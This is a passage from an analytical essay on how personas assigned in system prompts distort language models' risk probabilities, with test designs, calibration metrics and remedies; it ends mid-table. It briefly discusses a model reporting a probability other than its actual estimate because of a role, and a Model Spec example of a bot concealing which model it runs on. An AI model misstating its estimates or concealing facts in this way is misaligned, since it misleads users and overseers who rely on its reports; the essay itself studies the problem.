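Another kind of objection challenges the premise that readers act on the number as an estimate of the world. An actor who plays a doctor and gives a patient a week to live has not misjudged anyone's health. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role Play with Large Language Models*, suggest thinking of chatbots as playing characters, so that we aren't tempted to read human beliefs and motives into what they write. On this view, a model playing a nervous physician could be acting the part accurately when it says 50%, and the number would be miscalibrated only if somebody were offering it as an estimate.

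This defence depends on what the user knows. The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's (2025) description of how its models should behave, allows untrue statements where "a reasonable user would not expect veracity", such as in creative writing and role-play. We can apply the same test to a probability.

| Product | What the user knows | What the probability is |
|---|---|---|
| A game with a gloomy ship's doctor | The doctor is fictional | Part of the story |
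| A course in which medical students correct an overconfident trainee | The trainee's mistakes are deliberate | Part of the exercise |
| An investment site that offers "the short seller's case" | The case is one-sided, but not by how much | Advocacy |
| A symptom checker whose system prompt assigns a role | Probably nothing about the role | An estimate |

In most advisory products, the user is in the position described in the last row. The developer writes the role, and OpenAI notes that users typically see only the messages meant for them. Telling users the role wouldn't help much. A patient who knew that the adviser was playing a cautious doctor would still need to know how many points the caution had added, which could be 20 for one patient and zero for another.

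Experiments suggest that people don't correct well for a model's confidence on their own. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the accuracy when they read the models' ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's own confidence, people judged the answers more accurately. Since expert roles tend to lengthen replies, a role could make readers more confident without changing the stated probability.

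Wording also affects whether people follow an answer. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with first-person doubt, people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. A bold role that removed first-person doubt would probably lead more people to follow wrong answers.

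An older forecasting experiment gives some support to the opposite view, that readers can cope with a slanted adviser. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues had 991 people forecast six quantities with one of three assistants. Two ran on GPT-4 Turbo, one prompted to follow the practices of superforecasters and the other to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control was an older, weaker model that gave no forecasts. Both GPT-4 Turbo assistants improved accuracy by 24% to 28% over the control.

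The deliberately flawed assistant was still useful, perhaps because it supplied relevant facts and people ignored its worst advice. But it was compared with a weaker assistant that didn't make predictions, so we can't conclude that the flaws were harmless. One unusual question had a large influence on the results. Without it, the superforecaster prompt improved accuracy by 41% and the flawed one by 29%. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that the flaws may have made the assistant less helpful. Participants could also question the assistant at length, which isn't possible when a patient gets only one reply or a rule closes alerts automatically.

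### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI gives each of its rules a level of authority, which determines who can override it and how. This affects what a one-sentence role can change. The rules below come from the October 2025 edition.

| Rule | How a developer can override it | What it implies for a role |
|---|---|---|
| Do not lie | Only by an explicit instruction | "You are a bold adviser" doesn't license a false probability |
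| Make correct factual claims | Only by an explicit instruction | The same, unless users wouldn't expect the truth |
| Express uncertainty | Explicitly or by implication | A bold role might remove the hedges |

A persona can thus change how a model expresses doubt more easily than it can change what the model claims. OpenAI also committed not to let customisation in ChatGPT and its other consumer products override any rule above the lowest level. The lowest level includes the rule on expressing uncertainty but not the rule on lying. OpenAI encouraged outside developers to do the same but did not require it.

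OpenAI treats explicit instructions differently. In one of its examples, a developer tells a bot named Fred to conceal which model it runs on, and OpenAI approves of a reply in which Fred claims not to be sure. By the same logic, the rule on lying would not stop a developer from ordering a symptom checker to report at least a 50% risk for everyone. However, OpenAI warns that using its models to mislead people may violate its usage policies.

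The rule on lying also can't guarantee calibration, because it concerns intentionally untrue statements. A model may be dishonest if its role makes it report something other than its actual estimate, but if the role changes the estimate itself, the model can report it honestly and still be wrong. The rule on correct claims covers honest but wrong estimates, though it is much harder to call a single probability incorrect than a date.

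In the same edition, OpenAI says that the facts in an answer to an objective question "should not differ based on how the user's question is phrased." It wrote this to discourage sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users to please them. The reasoning extends to roles, because the job title a developer gives the model is no better evidence about a patient than the user's wording.

OpenAI also ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Under this ranking, dropping the hedges brings a benefit $g$ when the answer is right and an extra harm $\ell$ when it is wrong. By the same reasoning as for sending a patient to hospital, the model should drop them when its probability of being right is above $\ell/(g+\ell)$.

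If the extra harm of sounding confident when wrong equals the benefit of sounding confident when right, the model should sound confident whenever it is more than 50% sure. If the harm is nine times as large as the benefit, as it might be in an emergency department, the model should sound confident only when it is more than 90% sure. A model that is 80% sure should therefore sound confident in the first case and hesitant in the second, but report 80% in both. OpenAI likewise asked its models to express uncertainty more explicitly when the stakes are high. But it also told them not to give percentages unless asked, so many users would notice the change in tone without learning that the number had stayed the same.

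OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describes an August 2026 update to these rules that clarified how models should handle unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". OpenAI announced a larger revision on October 29 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which reorganised the rules around five values. One of them is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A role that made a model sound surer than it is would conflict with that value.

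The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The new version keeps the levels of authority. Instructions can still override guidelines, the lowest level, by implication, but only an explicit instruction can override the rules one level up. He reviews sycophancy and lying separately, so the wording of those rules may have changed. He also quotes a rule that a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even in something described as a simulation, unless explicitly instructed otherwise. The rule is about actions, but the reasoning also fits a probability estimate that closes a security alert, because the alert stays closed even if the model was only playing a relaxed analyst.

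Anthropic's new constitution asks all current Claude models to be "broadly ethical", which includes being honest. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. If honesty is part of Claude's character, we would expect Claude to stay honest in a different role, as a person should after moving from one hospital department to another. Either could still make honest mistakes about how common emergencies are in the new setting.

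### Do values belong in a judgment of risk?

So far we have assumed that how bad a mistake would be should affect the decision threshold but not the probability. Philosophers of science have argued about this for more than seventy years.

Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't avoid considering how bad a mistake would be. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on the consequences of being wrong. For example, we would want better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. A model that labels the accountant's login "benign" has also accepted a hypothesis. By Rudner's argument, it should need more evidence for that label if the account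 can send payments.

Richard Jeffrey (1956) replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that scientists should assign probabilities and leave acceptance to the people who have to act. The same hypothesis matters to many decisions, and a mistake does more harm in some than in others, so no single standard of evidence can suit them all. In the login example, the security team must decide whether to phone the accountant, and the company's bank must decide whether to freeze its payments. Both can apply their own thresholds to the same 30% probability. If the model adjusted that probability to reflect the bank's concerns, it would mislead the security team.

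Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who announces a probability of 30% must accept that the evidence supports 30%, which is itself a hypothesis. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a statement about it. Rudner's point still has some force for a language model that reasons in writing, because the model has to stop checking at some point and commit to a number, and how long it should check depends on the stakes. A role could therefore properly lead a model to search more records and arrive at a different probability, but the model would then be judging from different evidence.

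Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, found value judgments at an earlier stage. Her main example was research on whether dioxins cause cancer, where pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting a borderline slide as a tumour risks needless regulation, while counting it as healthy risks leaving people exposed. These choices shape the data before anyone calculates a probability.

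Security logs contain borderline evidence too. Suppose the model can't tell whether the accountant's login really came from abroad or went through a privacy service that only makes it look foreign, and the two are equally likely. The chance of an intrusion is 40% if the login was foreign and 5% if it wasn't. A cautious analyst might count it as foreign and report 40%, while a relaxed one might report 5%. But neither has to choose, because the model can carry the doubt through the calculation:

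$$0.5\times40\%+0.5\times5\%=22.5\%$$

This takes the value judgment out of that step. Some value judgments remain, since the even odds and the two conditional estimates rest on earlier choices about what to count, but a role has much less to influence than Douglas's argument might suggest. In her later book *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas herself limits how scientists may use values. They can use them to help decide how much evidence is enough, but must not treat wanting a conclusion to be true as a reason to believe it.

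Another practical reason to keep caution out of the probability is that somebody may add it again later. Suppose a manager considers a missed attack four times as bad as a false alarm and therefore acts on any alert above 20%. If a cautious role triples the model's low probabilities, the model reports an alert with a true probability of 7% as 21%, and the manager acts on it. The company is then behaving as if a missed attack were 14 times as bad as a false alarm, a ratio that nobody chose and the manager can't see.

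Unlike probability estimates, decision thresholds are supposed to reflect how harmful each kind of error would be. A role may properly change a recommendation if it specifies whose losses the model should consider. "You advise a ward with two free beds" does this, while "you are cautious" mostly doesn't. Even with a role like the first, the hospital should choose the threshold, since it and its patients bear the consequences.

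Severity ratings fall between probabilities and thresholds because they depend partly on how much the rater thinks each harm matters, as with the privacy officer and the finance director. If the scale has written rules about which harms to count, the model should follow them in every role, because other teams will compare "High" in one report with "High" in another and need the word to mean the same thing. A company that wants the privacy officer's priorities can write them into the scale.

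### Several roles and one average

Another defence of role effects is that disagreement can be useful. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, asked people to guess the dates of historical events, then to suppose that their first guess was wrong and guess again for different reasons. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than the first, and the improvement was larger than when people guessed twice without these instructions. Roles might similarly lead a language model to consider different reasons.

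The arithmetic is encouraging, up to a point. If $K$ roles give probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$ with average $\bar p$, and $y$ is the outcome, then

$$(\bar p-y)^2=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k-y)^2-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k-\bar p)^2$$

The left side, the squared error of the roles' average forecast, equals the mean of their individual squared errors minus the spread of their forecasts. It therefore never exceeds that mean, and it is lower whenever the roles disagree. But the average forecast can still do worse than the best role. Suppose a relaxed analyst gives an alert a 10% chance of being malicious, a neutral analyst 30% and a wary analyst 50%, and the alert is benign. Their squared errors are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.25, with a mean of 0.117. The average forecast, 30%, has a squared error of 0.09, which is lower than that mean but the same as the neutral analyst's error and higher than the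 relaxed analyst's.

If roles shift every estimate in a predictable direction, averaging the estimates across roles mostly cancels the shifts the roles introduced. Averaging helps more if the roles make different mistakes on different cases. It can't remove an error that all the roles share, and they all run on the same model.

Averaging calibrated estimates can also spoil their calibration. Suppose half of all alerts are malicious, and two roles each notice a different clue. Each role is calibrated and says 80%. If the clues are independent among malicious alerts and among benign ones, the two together put the probability at 94%:

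$$\frac{0.8\times0.8}{0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2}=0.94$$

The average is still 80%, which is too low. If both roles noticed the same clue, 80% would be correct. To combine the roles' estimates properly, a developer has to know how much of their evidence overlaps.

Using opposing personas inside a system is compatible with the argument for invariance, because the user receives only the final estimate. A system can have an optimist and a pessimist debate a risk, but the estimate it gives the user should not depend on which of them the developer chose to give the final answer.

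### The best case for each standard

Strict invariance is easiest to defend where one organisation uses the same model in several roles. Suppose an insurer asks a model how likely a warehouse is to flood this year, and the model estimates 3% as a sales adviser but 5% as a cautious underwriter. The insurer sells $1 million of cover for $30,000 based on the first estimate, then buys identical cover from another insurer for $50,000 because the second estimate makes that price seem fair. It loses $20,000 whether or not the warehouse floods, since any payout it owes is matched by the one it receives.

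Conditional invariance would also prevent this loss, as long as both prompts described the same warehouse and the same year. The strict rule's special advantage is that it is easy to enforce, because an auditor can swap the role, compare the numbers and reject any difference without arguing about what the job title might have implied.

The case for conditional invariance is that the strict rule sometimes requires a model to ignore good evidence. If the role is the only sign that a patient is in an emergency department, a model that disregards it will underestimate the danger. A doctor who joined a telephone consultation and learned only that the caller was in an emergency department would take that into account. Conditional invariance allows the model to do the same, but requires the same judgment under every role once the prompt describes the setting. Its weakness is that somebody has to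 judge whether the description is complete.

A model should be judged on how closely it matches its role when the user wants to know what a certain kind of person would say or do. A law school might want a simulated prosecution expert who overstates an offender's risk as real ones do, so that students can practise cross-examination. A bank might want to predict how nervous customers will react to a fall in share prices. For these users, an unbiased estimate of the offender's risk or the market's prospects would be a failed simulation. Calibration still matters, but it should be checked against what real experts say or real customers do. If a well-calibrated model predicts that 40% of nervous customers will sell, about 40% of them will.

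Most advisory products are used to assess a patient, a login or a loan, so fidelity to the persona is no reason for their developers to accept a slanted probability. Conditional invariance is the better standard for these products. When the prompt already states the setting, the base rate and the definition of the outcome, conditional invariance is equivalent to strict invariance, so an auditor can use the strict test, which is simpler.

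## How to test whether a role distorts risk judgments, and how to reduce the effect

Under conditional invariance, changing the role should not change the model's probability estimate once the prompt states the setting, the base rate and the definition of the outcome. Developers can test this without access to the model's internals, using cases with known outcomes and prompts that are identical except for the role.

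### Cases and prompts

The cases should come from at least two settings, one where the outcome is common and one where it is rare, such as an emergency department and a family practice. In a single setting, a role that raises every estimate can appear to improve judgment, as may have happened with the suspected strokes. Someone who has not seen the model's answers must establish every outcome, and the outcomes should not have been public before the model's training ended.

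Records of many similar cases are more informative than single outcomes. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used two real datasets, on heart disease and diabetes, and sorted patients into groups of at least 100 with the same recorded characteristics. It took the share with the disease in each group as the true probability.

Each case then goes to the model under several prompts:

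| Condition | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| No role | No identity sentence | The reference |
| Neutral assistant | "You are a helpful assistant." | Shows the effect of assigning any identity |
| Matched profession | "You are an emergency physician." | Measures the role the developer wants to use |
| Mismatched profession | "You are a tax accountant." | Shows whether the profession matters |
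| Irrelevant detail | "Your favorite color is green." | Measures prompt noise |
| Rewording | "Act as a doctor in an emergency department." | Shows how much depends on phrasing |

The mismatched profession matters because an effect that seems to come from expertise may appear with any job title. In the accuracy tests by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, experts in the right field, a related field and an unrelated field performed about equally well on most tasks. Each step closer to the right field raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

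The irrelevant sentence guards against a similar mistake, which is crediting the role with a change that any added text could cause. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), approving, critical and irrelevant remarks in the prompt all raised the stated confidence of three small open models. Approval had the largest effect, but a researcher who tested only approval would have overestimated how much of the rise was due to the approval itself.

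### Three separate requests

The model should give its probability, severity rating and recommendation in separate conversations, because a number it has just written can influence what it writes next. Yamin and colleagues used separate conversations for probabilities and decisions when they tested GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on 200 cases from each of four diagnostic tasks. They repeated every request five times.

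In all 16 combinations of model and task that the researchers tested, the model's decision contained information about the patient's condition that its stated probability lacked. When they predicted the condition from both the decision and the probability, instead of from the probability alone, the squared error fell by about 15% on average for Llama and by 5% to 6% for the other models, though for some of these the gain was not clearly above zero. So if a role changes a recommendation but not the stated probability, the most likely explanation is a new threshold. However, the role may also have changed an estimate that the model uses but doesn't report.

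For severity, the prompt should include the scale's written rules, and the researcher should record whether each grade was higher or lower than the reference. With 200 cases, ten prompts, three requests and five repeats, the test takes 30,000 short calls to the model.

### Adding the base rate and the costs

The researcher then repeats the test with more information in the prompt, preferably adding the base rate and the costs separately because they should have different effects.

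If the prompt states the base rate, the setting, how the cases were selected and what counts as the outcome, the model's probabilities should differ less between roles. If this information shrinks a role's effect from 20 percentage points to 2, the role was mostly changing the estimates by implying a particular setting.

Telling the model how bad each kind of mistake is should make its recommendations more similar across roles without changing its probabilities. If a model raises its estimate of the chance of a stroke from 10% to 20% after reading that a missed stroke is 19 times as bad as a needless referral, it is mixing the harm of a mistake into the probability, even if it gives the same estimate in every role.

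### The shift in log-odds

The simplest measure of a role effect compares each case with itself. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, measure it as a change in log-odds, the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. If the model gives case $i$ the probability $p_{i0}$ with no role and $p_{ir}$ with role $r$, the shift is

$$d_i=\ln\frac{p_{ir}}{1-p_{ir}}-\ln\frac{p_{i0}}{1-p_{i0}}$$

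They calculated it from the token probabilities of two answers, but it also works with stated probabilities. Log-odds are convenient because changing the base rate shifts them by the same amount in every case, as in the stroke example.

A role that adds 0.7 to the log-odds doubles the odds, since $e^{0.7}\approx2$:

| Without the role | With the role |
|---|---|
| 2% | 4% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 50% | 67% |
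| 90% | 95% |

A manager who investigates alerts at 30% or more would skip the second case if the model gave its estimate without the role, but investigate it if the model had the role. The role pushes only estimates between about 17.5% and 30% over the threshold, so the share of reversed actions depends on how many cases fall in that range. Researchers should report how often the recommendation reverses in each direction, and compare this with how often it changes when they repeat the same prompt.

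Probabilities of exactly 0% or 100% have infinite log-odds, so the researcher has to decide beforehand how to treat them, for example by replacing them with 0.5% and 99.5%.

### The calibration intercept and slope

The shift shows how far apart two roles are, but not which of them is closer to the truth. For that, the researcher can fit a line, separately for each role, that relates the stated log-odds to the outcomes. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* gives the usual formula:

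$$\ln\frac{P(y=1)}{1-P(y=1)}=\alpha+\beta\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $p$ is the stated probability, $\alpha$ is the calibration intercept and $\beta$ is the calibration slope. Perfect calibration gives an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A negative intercept suggests the model overstates the risk. A slope below 1 suggests its estimates are too extreme, with low risks rated too low and high risks too high.

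If a role adds 0.7 to every log-odds a calibrated model gives, the intercept becomes −0.7 and the slope stays at 1. If a bold role instead multiplies every log-odds by 1.5, turning 20% into 11% and 80% into 89%, the intercept stays at 0 and the slope falls to 0.67.

Neither the slope nor the intercept is enough alone. Stevens and Poppe (2018), in *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration*, reviewed 40 papers that used the slope and found that 30 interpreted it as a measure of calibration. But the role that doubles everyone's odds has a perfect slope even though it overstates the risk. The intercept can also mislead, because it describes only the error at a stated 50% when the slope is far from 1. Comparing the average estimate with the overall rate of the outcome shows whether the estimates are too high or too low on average.

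### Splitting the Brier score

A role can also make a model better or worse at telling cases apart, which the intercept and slope may miss. Researchers can separate this ability from calibration by splitting the Brier score into three parts:

$$\text{Brier score}=\text{miscalibration}-\text{resolution}+\text{uncertainty}$$

Resolution, also called discrimination, is how much the model's score improves from separating high-risk cases from low-risk ones. Uncertainty is the score the model would get by predicting the base rate for every case. It depends only on the cases, so it is the same for every role.

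Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, proposed a way to calculate the three parts without choosing bins. The researcher fits a curve that relates stated probabilities to outcomes and never falls, then replaces each stated probability with its value on the curve. Miscalibration is how much this replacement improves the Brier score. Resolution is how much better the corrected probabilities score than the base rate does.

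The curve is fitted to the same outcomes it helps to judge, so it can make the model look better than it is when there are few cases. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) warns of this and compares the parts only within a dataset, because the uncertainty changes with the base rate. For the same reason, every role should judge the same cases.

### A worked example

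In a made-up example, a company has 1,000 alerts, 160 of them malicious. With no role, its model is perfectly calibrated. It gives 600 alerts a 5% chance of being malicious, 300 alerts 20% and 100 alerts 70%. The "alarmed" role adds 0.7 to the log-odds of each estimate, and the "bold" role multiplies them by 1.5. Under the "inattentive" role, the model doesn't distinguish between the two lower groups and gives all 900 of those alerts 10%, which is the share of them that are malicious.

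| Measure | No role | Alarmed | Bold | Inattentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | 16% | 24% | 12% | 16% |
| Average shift in log-odds | – | +0.70 | −1.05 | +0.21 |
| Calibration intercept | 0 | −0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.098 | 0.106 | 0.101 | 0.102 |
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.032 |
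| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Actions reversed at a 30% threshold | – | 30% | 0% | 0% |

Although the Brier scores are close, the alarmed role sends 300 more alerts to the security team, 240 of them harmless. The bold role lowers the average estimate to 12%, because most alerts were already below 50%, but it reverses no actions at this threshold. At a threshold of 15%, it would keep 60 attacks from reaching the team, because alerts at 20% would drop to 11%. The inattentive role would hold back the same 60, and only its resolution and AUROC show that its advice is worse.

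### How expected calibration error can mislead

In this example, the alarmed role overstates the danger and the bold role mostly understates it, but the ECE values don't show this difference because ECE has no sign. A role that sends healthy patients to hospital can have the same ECE as one that keeps stroke patients at home.

Expected calibration error (ECE) also depends on the bins. Suppose a model estimates a 22% chance that an alert is malicious for half of its alerts and 28% for the other half, but the actual rates are 12% and 38%. With ten equal bins, all the alerts fall between 20% and 30%. The average estimate and the actual rate in that bin are both 25%, so the ECE is zero. With twenty equal bins, the two halves fall into separate bins, each off by 10 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.10.

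This problem may be small in practice. When Kim and Kang replaced ten-bin ECE with three other estimators, the difference in calibration between stated confidence and token probability changed by 0.027 or less on average. Varying the number of bins between 5 and 50 did not change how often a change of prompt reversed which of the two looked better calibrated.

Opposite errors in different groups are harder to detect. In the earlier example, the single estimate of 65% for both settings would have an ECE of zero, although the right answers were 86% in the emergency department and 11% in the family practice. Changing the bins would not expose the errors, because every patient has the same estimate, so the researcher has to calculate the measures separately for each setting.

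ECE also rewards uninformative answers, as with the flat role that gave every alert 30%.

### How many cases the test needs

Suppose a role shifts the average estimate by 5 percentage points, and the differences between paired answers have a standard deviation of 20 points. For a test at the 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting the shift, the number of cases is

$$n=\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\times20}{5}\right)^2\approx126$$

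Halving the shift to 2.5 points quadruples the number to about 500.

Repeating each request can reduce the number of cases needed. Suppose the standard deviation of 20 points combines 16 points from random variation between runs with 12 from real differences in how the role affects each case (the squares add up, $16^2+12^2=20^2$). Averaging five repeats would then lower the standard deviation to 14 points and the number of cases needed to about 62. Even with unlimited repeats, about 46 cases would be needed, because the role would still affect some cases more than others.

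These numbers are enough to detect a shift between roles but not to judge which role is more accurate. We compare both roles' estimates with the same outcomes, so the difference between their average errors equals the difference between their average estimates. To judge which average is closer to the truth, we need a precise estimate of the true rate. With 126 cases and a true rate of about 20%, the 95% interval extends roughly 7 points either way, which is too wide to show which of two roles 5 points apart is more accurate. Narrowing it to 2.5 points either way takes about 980 cases.

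### Showing that a role has no important effect

As *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* explains, failing to find a significant difference isn't evidence that there is none, so it doesn't show that the role is harmless. The test may have had too few cases to detect a difference, as may have happened with the medical specialists whose recommendations seemed to agree.

An equivalence test can show that an effect is too small to matter, though no test can show that it is exactly zero. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the usual method, two one-sided tests. The researcher chooses a margin, such as 3 points, and tests whether the data rule out both effects of +3 or more and effects of −3 or less. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −3 and +3.

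Suppose 126 cases show an average shift of 2 points with a standard deviation of 20. The 95% interval runs from −1.5 to 5.5, so the shift is not statistically significant. The 90% interval runs from −0.9 to 4.9. The role passes with a margin of 5 points but fails with a margin of 3, so a researcher who chose the margin after seeing the data could get either result.

The margin should reflect what people would notice or act on. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of a 100-millimetre pain scale, on which 9 millimetres is the point where patients with back pain say they feel "slightly better". For a role, a developer could set the margin at the largest shift that would reverse fewer than 1% of actions. Smaller margins require more cases. If the true effect is zero, a test needs about 137 cases for an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 5 points, and about 860 with a margin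 of 2.

A role can also pass a test of the average shift if it adds 20 points in half of the cases and subtracts 20 in the rest, because the changes cancel out. The test therefore needs a separate margin for the share of cases in which the role reverses the action.

### Comparing the role with prompt noise

Adding a role also changes the prompt's wording, and the wording alone may shift the model's stated confidence. The robustness scores in *Calibration Is Not Enough* give a rough idea of the size of this effect. Each score is one minus the average standard deviation of stated confidence across rewordings. The scores imply an average standard deviation of about 1.4 points when researchers reworded the request for an answer and about 8.7 points when they reworded the request for confidence. A role effect of 5 points would exceed the first figure but not the second.

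Yamin and colleagues made a similar comparison by telling the models that they would be scored by squared error. This instruction changed the probabilities stated by GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 about as much as asking the original question again did, but it changed those stated by Llama 4 Scout substantially more.

A test needs several wordings of each role as well as many cases. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026), three descriptions of a native speaker mostly changed two models' advice in the same direction, but the size and statistical significance of the changes depended on the description. For example, one wording of an emergency role might add 0.7 to the log-odds of a model's risk estimates. That shift stands out if ten irrelevant sentences produce shifts between −0.2 and +0.2, but not if they produce shifts between −0.9 and +0.9. Adding cases would only measure the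 effect of that one wording more precisely, so five wordings that all shift the estimates the same way would be better evidence.

### Which remedies researchers have tested

If the test reveals a distortion, there is little evidence that telling the model to be calibrated will correct it. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, an instruction to match stated confidence to the model's internal probabilities had no significant effect. In Schoenegger and colleagues' study, a warning about overconfidence barely changed the forecasts. Other remedies are more promising, but few researchers have tried them with assigned roles.

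| Remedy | What it could correct | Known tests with roles |
|---|---|---|
| Make the estimate without the role and use the role only for wording | Any effect on the estimate | Accuracy only |
| Recalibrate under the deployed prompt | A consistent shift or stretch | None |
| State base rates and costs | A guessed setting or threshold | Base rate only, in one loan experiment |
| Average over roles | Shifts in opposite directions | None that measured calibration |
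| Ask for confidence apart from the answer | General overconfidence | Role effects remained |
| Practise with scored feedback | General overconfidence | None |

### Keeping the role out of the estimate

A product can call the model twice. In the first call, the model has no role and returns the probability, the severity and the recommendation. In the second, it has the role and explains those results to the user. The product's code copies the probability from the first call into the reply, so the second call can't change it.

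Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested a looser version, in which a model answered without a persona and then revised the answer in character. In the two largest models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, this reduced the damage from irrelevant names and colours and kept the benefits of expert roles. Instructing these models that irrelevant attributes should not affect the quality of the answer had the same effect. But across all nine models, these methods did not improve robustness, and they made expert roles less useful. The researchers measured accuracy, so we don't know how the methods affect calibration. Copying the original number is safer than letting the model revise it, and should also work for small models because it doesn't require them to follow an instruction.

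A confident tone can still make readers trust the number too much, and leaving out a role that helps the model notice important details makes the estimate worse. The developer should therefore make the first call with whichever prompt has the best Brier score in the test, even if it contains a role. Once that prompt is fixed, editing the character that users meet can't change the probabilities.

### Recalibrating under the deployed prompt

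If a role distorts estimates in a consistent way, a program can correct them afterwards. It takes the intercept and slope from past cases and calculates

$$p_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha+\beta\ln\frac{p}{1-p})}}$$

For the alarmed role, with an intercept of −0.7 and a slope of 1, this turns 33% back into 20%.

The correction has to be fitted under the prompt that the product uses. Kim and Kang fitted corrections to token probabilities under one prompt and applied them to the same answers under another. In all 20 combinations of model and question set, the Brier score was worse than with a correction fitted under the matching prompt. The mismatch raised the score by an average of 0.05 to 0.15, depending on the method and on which prompt was used for fitting, while scores with the matching prompt were only 0.17 to 0.20. Their prompts differed by more than a role sentence, so changing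 only the role may do less harm.

Small changes in wording can still matter. Zhou and colleagues estimated how strongly various persona attributes affected the answers of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters under one wording, then tried to predict the effects under another. In all six pairs of models tested, re-estimating the effects from the new wording gave significantly better predictions than rescaling the old estimates. Developers should refit the correction whenever they rewrite the role or change the model.

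Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025) found in *Influences on LLM Calibration* that a similar two-number correction improved the token probabilities of 12 open models. But the corrected probabilities were still worse calibrated where the models were less accurate, so a correction fitted on easy cases may not suit hard ones.

Recalibration also can't recover information the model didn't use. If its slope is positive, it keeps the cases in the same order, so it wouldn't help with the inattentive role.

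### Stating base rates and costs

Stating the base rate helps only if the model uses it correctly. *BASIL* (2025) cites earlier work in which language models' beliefs departed further from Bayes' rule than people's did. Those models are now old, but the same weakness would explain why giving GPT-3.5 the lender's average figures only partly reduced its overprediction of defaults.

A program can do the arithmetic instead. If a model is calibrated where the base rate is $b_0$ and the product serves a setting where it is $b_1$, the program adds

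$$\ln\frac{b_1}{1-b_1}-\ln\frac{b_0}{1-b_0}$$

to the log-odds. Moving from a network where 30% of alerts are malicious to one where 10% are subtracts 1.35, which turns 50% into 21%. The adjustment assumes that the evidence in an alert is equally telling in both places.

The program can also account for the consequences of errors, by comparing the model's probability with a threshold that the hospital or company has chosen. The role then affects the decision only through the probability. But somebody has to write a separate rule for each kind of case that needs a different threshold.

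### Averaging over roles

If one role adds 0.7 to the log-odds and another subtracts 0.7, a calibrated 20% becomes 33% under the first and 11% under the second. Averaging the two probabilities gives 22%, and averaging their log-odds gives exactly 20%. But the shifts from real roles may not cancel out. When Llama-3.1-8B scored companies, averaging its scores as a short seller and as a long-only investor would still have given a result about 0.27 lower than its score as a neutral analyst.

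Repeating a single prompt seems to help only a little. In one comparison in *REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), models answered each question five times, and the share of matching answers served as their confidence. This lowered the average ECE from 0.311 to 0.296. Different roles might produce more varied mistakes than repeated answers do, but this needs testing, and each additional role requires another call.

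### Asking separately and practising with feedback

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, asking for confidence separately from the answer reduced overconfidence, but models asked this way were still more confident as experts than as laymen. The method can therefore lower confidence in general without removing the differences between roles.

Fang and colleagues tried to teach models about their own overconfidence without further training. In their method, REHEARSE, a model first plays 50 rounds of a game with multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. In each round it answers, states its confidence $c$ and receives a score. With four options, the scores are

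$$\text{right: }30\log_2(4c)\qquad\text{wrong: }30\log_2\frac{4(1-c)}{3}$$

In this game, an answer given with 90% confidence scores 55 points if it is right and loses 87 if it is wrong. At 99% confidence, a right answer scores only 5 points more, but a wrong one loses 187. The best strategy is to state one's true chance of being right. Each prompt includes the record of the game so far, including whether the model has been overconfident, followed by the new question and an instruction to think step by step.

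The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, o3-mini, Gemma-3-27B and gpt-oss-20B on academic questions, trivia and school mathematics. The averages were:

| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
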